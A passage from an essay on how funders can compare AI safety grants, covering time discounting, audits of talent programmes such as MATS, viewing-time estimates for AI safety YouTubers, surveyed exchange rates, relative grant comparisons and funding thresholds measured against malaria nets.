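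The results also depend heavily on the time discount. CAIS assumed that research a year from now is worth 20% less than research today, partly because early work can shape a young field. At that rate, six research years in eight years' time are worth one now. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because it will be able to use better models, would need only 0.23 research years in eight years' time to match one now. This disagreement is much the same as the one about timelines. The discount rate doesn't affect the order of the three professional programmes, which all influence research straight away, but it can reverse comparisons between professional and student programmes.

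Changes in labour costs and job prospects mattered far less for most programmes. The models assign no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, and they include only the Atlas Fellowship's contribution to technical safety research, although the fellowship had broader aims. They also count research years as a benefit even if the research speeds up dangerous AI.

### Jobs and viewing time

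An intermediate measure helps only if someone collects the data. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 training programmes and found that none had published a comparison between participants and similar people who did not take part. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Such programmes have received at least $70 million.

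Without a comparison group, evaluators may credit a programme with careers that would have happened anyway. At MATS, which pairs trainees with experienced alignment researchers, 30% of the alumni who answered a survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field without the programme. Thomas-Walters adds that employers might have filled the same jobs with equally good people.

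Thomas-Walters proposes the same comparison as Sempere, between applicants who barely got in and those who barely missed out, since the programmes already hold application scores. Cohorts are small, with 60 trainees at MATS and 12 to 16 at another programme, so several programmes would probably have to pool their data. One commenter objected that the three best participants often matter more than all the others, and that this comparison would miss them. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are the most likely to have succeeded without the programme.

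A reply from MATS raised the deeper problem that near-term measures might be highly misleading about existential risk. For instance, people still disagree about whether RLHF made AI safer, so a count of the researchers who worked on it wouldn't show whether training them was a good idea. This is a fair objection to treating placements as the goal, but programmes should still find out whether they cause any placements.

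Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried a similar approach for public communication. They multiplied each channel's viewing time by three weights: how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how much the evaluator agrees with it. Good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting existing videos on YouTube would buy about 8. Those two figures have no quality weights, so some of the channels' advantage may come from the weights.

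Michaël Trazzi, one of the creators, objected to a score of 18 minutes per dollar, saying the estimate was wrong about viewing time by a factor of ten and used costs of $24,000 instead of $8,000. Correcting both raised the score to 389. Abramovitch stood by the higher costs and thought $26,000 would be more accurate because unpaid work should count. Using Trazzi's viewing time and Abramovitch's $26,000 gives a score of about 120.

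They could narrow the dispute this quickly because viewing time and working weeks are recorded. The weights can't be checked against records. Videos by Robert Miles, the best-known AI safety YouTuber, received 60 times the weight of Trazzi's longer ones, although Trazzi's second most popular video is an interview with Miles.

A measure can also be easy to check and still miss what a grant achieved. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* include a question on whether two organisations will publicly document that they used tools made by Transluce, a grant recipient, in an official evaluation after 1 August 2026. According to the forecast, many laboratories and government institutes already use the tools privately. So the answer could be no even if the grant did a lot of good.

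### Comparing projects directly

Choosing between a training programme and a YouTube channel requires an exchange rate between researchers and viewing time. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, Scott Alexander (2024) asked people with experience in AI alignment for such rates, using one extra technical researcher as the unit for valuing various goods. The median of the 50 usable answers was that one extra researcher is worth as much as $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker.

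The medians also implied that improving American AI policy by five percentage points was worth about $8.1 million, or 32.5 good makers of explanatory videos. One commenter found this absurdly low, given the government's power over AI companies. Another saw little difference between policies five points apart and would probably have chosen the video makers, but admitted to not having thought much about it. An exchange rate can show where people disagree, but the median answer is weak evidence about which grant to make.

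People can also skip the common unit and compare grants in pairs. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, tried this with six researchers and nine grants. The researchers used an app to estimate how many times as valuable one grant was as another, and software turned their answers into a single scale. They also grouped the grants, compared each with a reference grant in its group, and compared the reference grants with something larger, such as a year of Paul Christiano's work.

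The two methods should have given similar results, but a person's 90% ranges for the same grant often did not overlap between methods. After an hour's discussion, the participants' final ranges mostly overlapped, but this is limited evidence of agreement because one participant's range for a grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000. Sempere considers the convergence a weak sign of accuracy, since group pressure could also have produced it. The averaging method also could not combine positive estimates, which meant a grant had helped, with negative ones, which meant it had done harm.

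Relative values should stay much the same even if people change their minds about the size of the future. They also take only about three to five hours of work per grant. But they are hard to check. One participant gave 71% of the total value of all nine grants to a single grant for AI governance research at Oxford, and a reader can't infer the reasoning from that number alone.

Sempere also estimated the Oxford group's effect on existential risk step by step. The inputs were a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind would be the one to build it there, and a rise of five percentage points in the chance that it goes well. Multiplying these gives 16 basis points, but Sempere reported 8.1. For a second version, which used ranges as inputs, Sempere reported 52 basis points, but the inputs give only about 5. Readers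 can find these errors because the estimate lists its steps, and Sempere recommends explicit models like this over quick comparisons for important decisions.

In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere rated ten ways of evaluating projects and gave a "maybe" to both direct estimates of risk and relative comparisons. Direct estimates are so subjective that even the estimator may not trust them, and relative comparisons take time and can be opaque. Sempere recommended estimating intermediate outputs and checking projects against thresholds. A grantmaker can ask whether another available project is plainly better, whether the organisation is doing anything at all, and whether its costs are absurdly high or low for what it does.

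These checks are good at identifying terrible projects and obvious bargains, but they would rarely show whether the monitoring programme or the interpretability programme is better. Sempere advised against scoring projects on a checklist, because a project that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as valuable. Copying other funders can also fail, because they may all be waiting for one another to decide.

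### What a ranking cannot decide

A ranking of AI safety projects doesn't show whether any of them is worth funding. At the 2023 sceptics' p of 0.12%, the monitoring programme saves 960 expected lives, compared with 800 if its $4 million went to malaria nets. The interpretability programme saves 1,920, compared with 2,000 if its budget went to nets. At a p of 0.05%, both programmes save fewer lives than nets would, but the monitoring programme still ranks first of the two per dollar.

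To decide how much to spend in total, a funder has to know where on the list to stop, and that depends on the unverifiable inputs. Suppose the $100 million in the running example pays for scientists at CAIS's rate of 170 research years per $1 million. If f is 0.1%, the programme's margin over malaria nets is 20 to 1, so a project needs at least 8.5 research years per $1 million to match the nets. Everything in CAIS's table except the Atlas Fellowship meets this bar, at a total cost of about $1.7 million. If f is 0.01%, the bar rises to 85 research years per $1 million, and the funder should stop after $1.1 million. If f is 0.001%, only the workshop and the social event pass, at a total cost of $115,000.
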